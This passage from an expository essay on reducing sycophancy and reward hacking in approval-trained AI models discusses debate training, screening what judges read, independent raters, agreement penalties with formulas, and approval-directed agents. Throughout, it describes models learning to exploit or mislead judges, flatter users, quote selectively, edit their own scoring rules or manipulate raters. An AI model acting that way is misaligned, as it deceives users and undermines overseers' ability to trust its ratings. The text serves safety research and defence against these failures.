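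In most of these experiments, nobody trained the debaters to win. Training could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, which is approval training in which a model supplies the ratings. But they also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics problems became more accurate and also learned to exploit their judge.

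### Screening what the judge reads

Debate exposes the judge to two persuasive systems instead of one. Christiano suggested having weaker AI systems inspect a proposal first, which could reduce the risk of manipulation, and Saunders proposed specific rules. An automatic check could reject any answer outside a class that people have defined as safe. In a debate, each move might be limited to a direct quotation from a text written by people or a sentence from a list they had prepared. The judge could also reject anything she doesn't understand.

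For the restaurant letter, a program could remove every sentence that doesn't quote the accounts, the lease or published figures. This would prevent the model from inventing a lease date or praising the client's courage. The model could still quote selectively, as Wen and colleagues' models did, but an opposing debater could quote the passages it left out. The program would also remove good advice that nobody has written down before, so this approach suits routine letters better than difficult ones.

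### Separating the judge from the question

A developer can also collect ratings from independent raters instead of users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy. The benefit should depend on how many raters share the client's mistake. Suppose raters who share the mistake prefer a reply that endorses it 80% of the time, and raters who don't share it prefer that reply 45% of the time. If the client rates the replies, the endorsing one wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do it and a fifth of them share her mistake, it wins 52%, but if 60% share it, it wins 66%. Independent raters would therefore help most with personal misconceptions, such as a client's mistake about the terms of her own contract, and least with popular myths. A developer could test the conjecture fairly cheaply by having users and independent raters rate the same replies.

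She could also have judges write their own answers before they read the model's. Hubinger doubts that this would protect them, and Rahman and colleagues' results support his doubt. Every judge in their study recorded an answer and a confidence level before hearing any arguments. Judges kept their answer in only 49.3% of the 140 sessions where it was right and a single adviser argued against it.

Having judges write an answer first is still useful for measurement, because the developer can count how many the model has talked out of a correct answer. Among the mainstream judges, this happened in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. If the share rises during training, the model is probably getting better at misleading people, even if its overall approval looks good. To calculate the share, the developer needs some questions whose answers she knows.

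### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the judges' bias is hard to remove, the developer can correct for it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that stops approval training from making a model more sycophantic. Among all policies that endorse a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary approval training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by training on

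corrected reward = r − λA

where A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀) }

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's endorsing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If every endorsing reply earns 0.5 more than every correcting one, λ is 0.5 at any β, and the model still endorses the belief in 30% of its replies, as the base policy did.

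The right penalty can depend on the optimisation strength, β. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that correcting replies always earn 1, while endorsing replies earn 0 nine times in ten and 2 the tenth time. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but at β = 4 it has to be about 0.43. A developer who set the penalty at β = 1 and then trained at β = 4 would therefore have no protection.

The correction also doesn't stop training from making the model's flattery more effective. At β = 4 in this example, the model endorses the belief 30% of the time, no more often than before training, but 99.7% of those endorsements are now the kind judges rate most highly, up from 10%.

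All this requires a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a model judge, a small trained classifier or a measurement of the model's internal activity. They warn that users often imply their beliefs without stating them, that a neutral reply is hard to tell from a mild endorsement, and that training may favor replies that the detector misjudges. Even rare mistakes can matter. In the earlier example, where endorsing replies earn 0.5 more and the penalty is 0.5, if the detector misses one endorsing reply in ten, perhaps because the endorsement is subtle, endorsement rises from 30% to 41% at β = 4 and to 87% at β = 10. At β = 10, most of the endorsing replies are ones the detector misses.

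The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because the penalty applies only to those. If she applied it to every belief, the model would learn to contradict clients who were right. She can use the penalty for beliefs about the terms of a contract, which she can look up, but hardly for beliefs about whether the restaurant is a good idea.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It remains to be seen whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of approval training than a cruder penalty.

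### Asking the present judge about the plan

The changes so far leave the model trying to get a high rating from a judge it may have influenced. The researcher Abram Demski suggested in 2018 that an approval-directed agent could avoid this by consulting the judge as she is now. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, revives the idea. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's programme for building such agents, and Byrnes doubts that its methods would work well.)

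Demski started from a simpler problem. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring rule can do best by editing the rule to give higher scores. If the agent evaluates that plan with its current rule, the plan scores badly, because editing the rule achieves nothing that the current rule rewards. He applied the same reasoning to a human judge. An agent that wants a high rating later may brainwash the judge to get it, but if it first submits that plan to her, she rejects it.

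Suppose the advice model is considering a letter that leaves out the five-year lock-in to reassure the judge. She might rate the letter 0.8 if she read only the letter, but 0.1 if she learned of the plan behind it. A reward model trained on ratings of letters predicts the 0.8, while Demski's agent would act on the 0.1. This is close to Christiano's hope that a system's internal steps could also follow the overseer's approval.

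Byrnes argues that human pride already works like this. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty because someone he greatly admires values honesty. Alex would love this person's approval and might be able to get it by a trick. But when he considers the trick, he imagines the person being appalled by it, so the plan immediately feels bad to him, even if he is sure it would succeed. Other motives can still outweigh this feeling. Byrnes claims only that such a mechanism can exist in a capable mind, and he says he has no plan for building it into an AI system.

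He leaves two difficulties open. First, a person can't inspect every plan. Even people consider several plans a second, and an AI system's plans may be in a form that nobody can read. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the judge, and it isn't clear what happens when the substitute's verdicts differ from the judge's. One commenter thought that imagined approval might drift away from what is good without feedback to correct it.

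This difficulty is especially serious for a model that copies people poorly, because the substitute is an imitation of the judge. The substitute only has to predict her verdicts, which may be easier than writing her letters, but the models in Baig and colleagues' test also predicted researchers' verdicts poorly.

The second difficulty is that the substitute has only the judge's current knowledge. If an AI system inventing a new technology considers a plan that depends on a concept the judge has never heard of, her current opinion of the plan is worth little. A commenter suggested rewarding the system for explanations that the simulated judge can understand, and having the simulated judge reject any plan the system can't explain. That would rule out some nonsense, but it would also reward explanations that merely seem clear, and the substitute would need some way to tell these from true ones.
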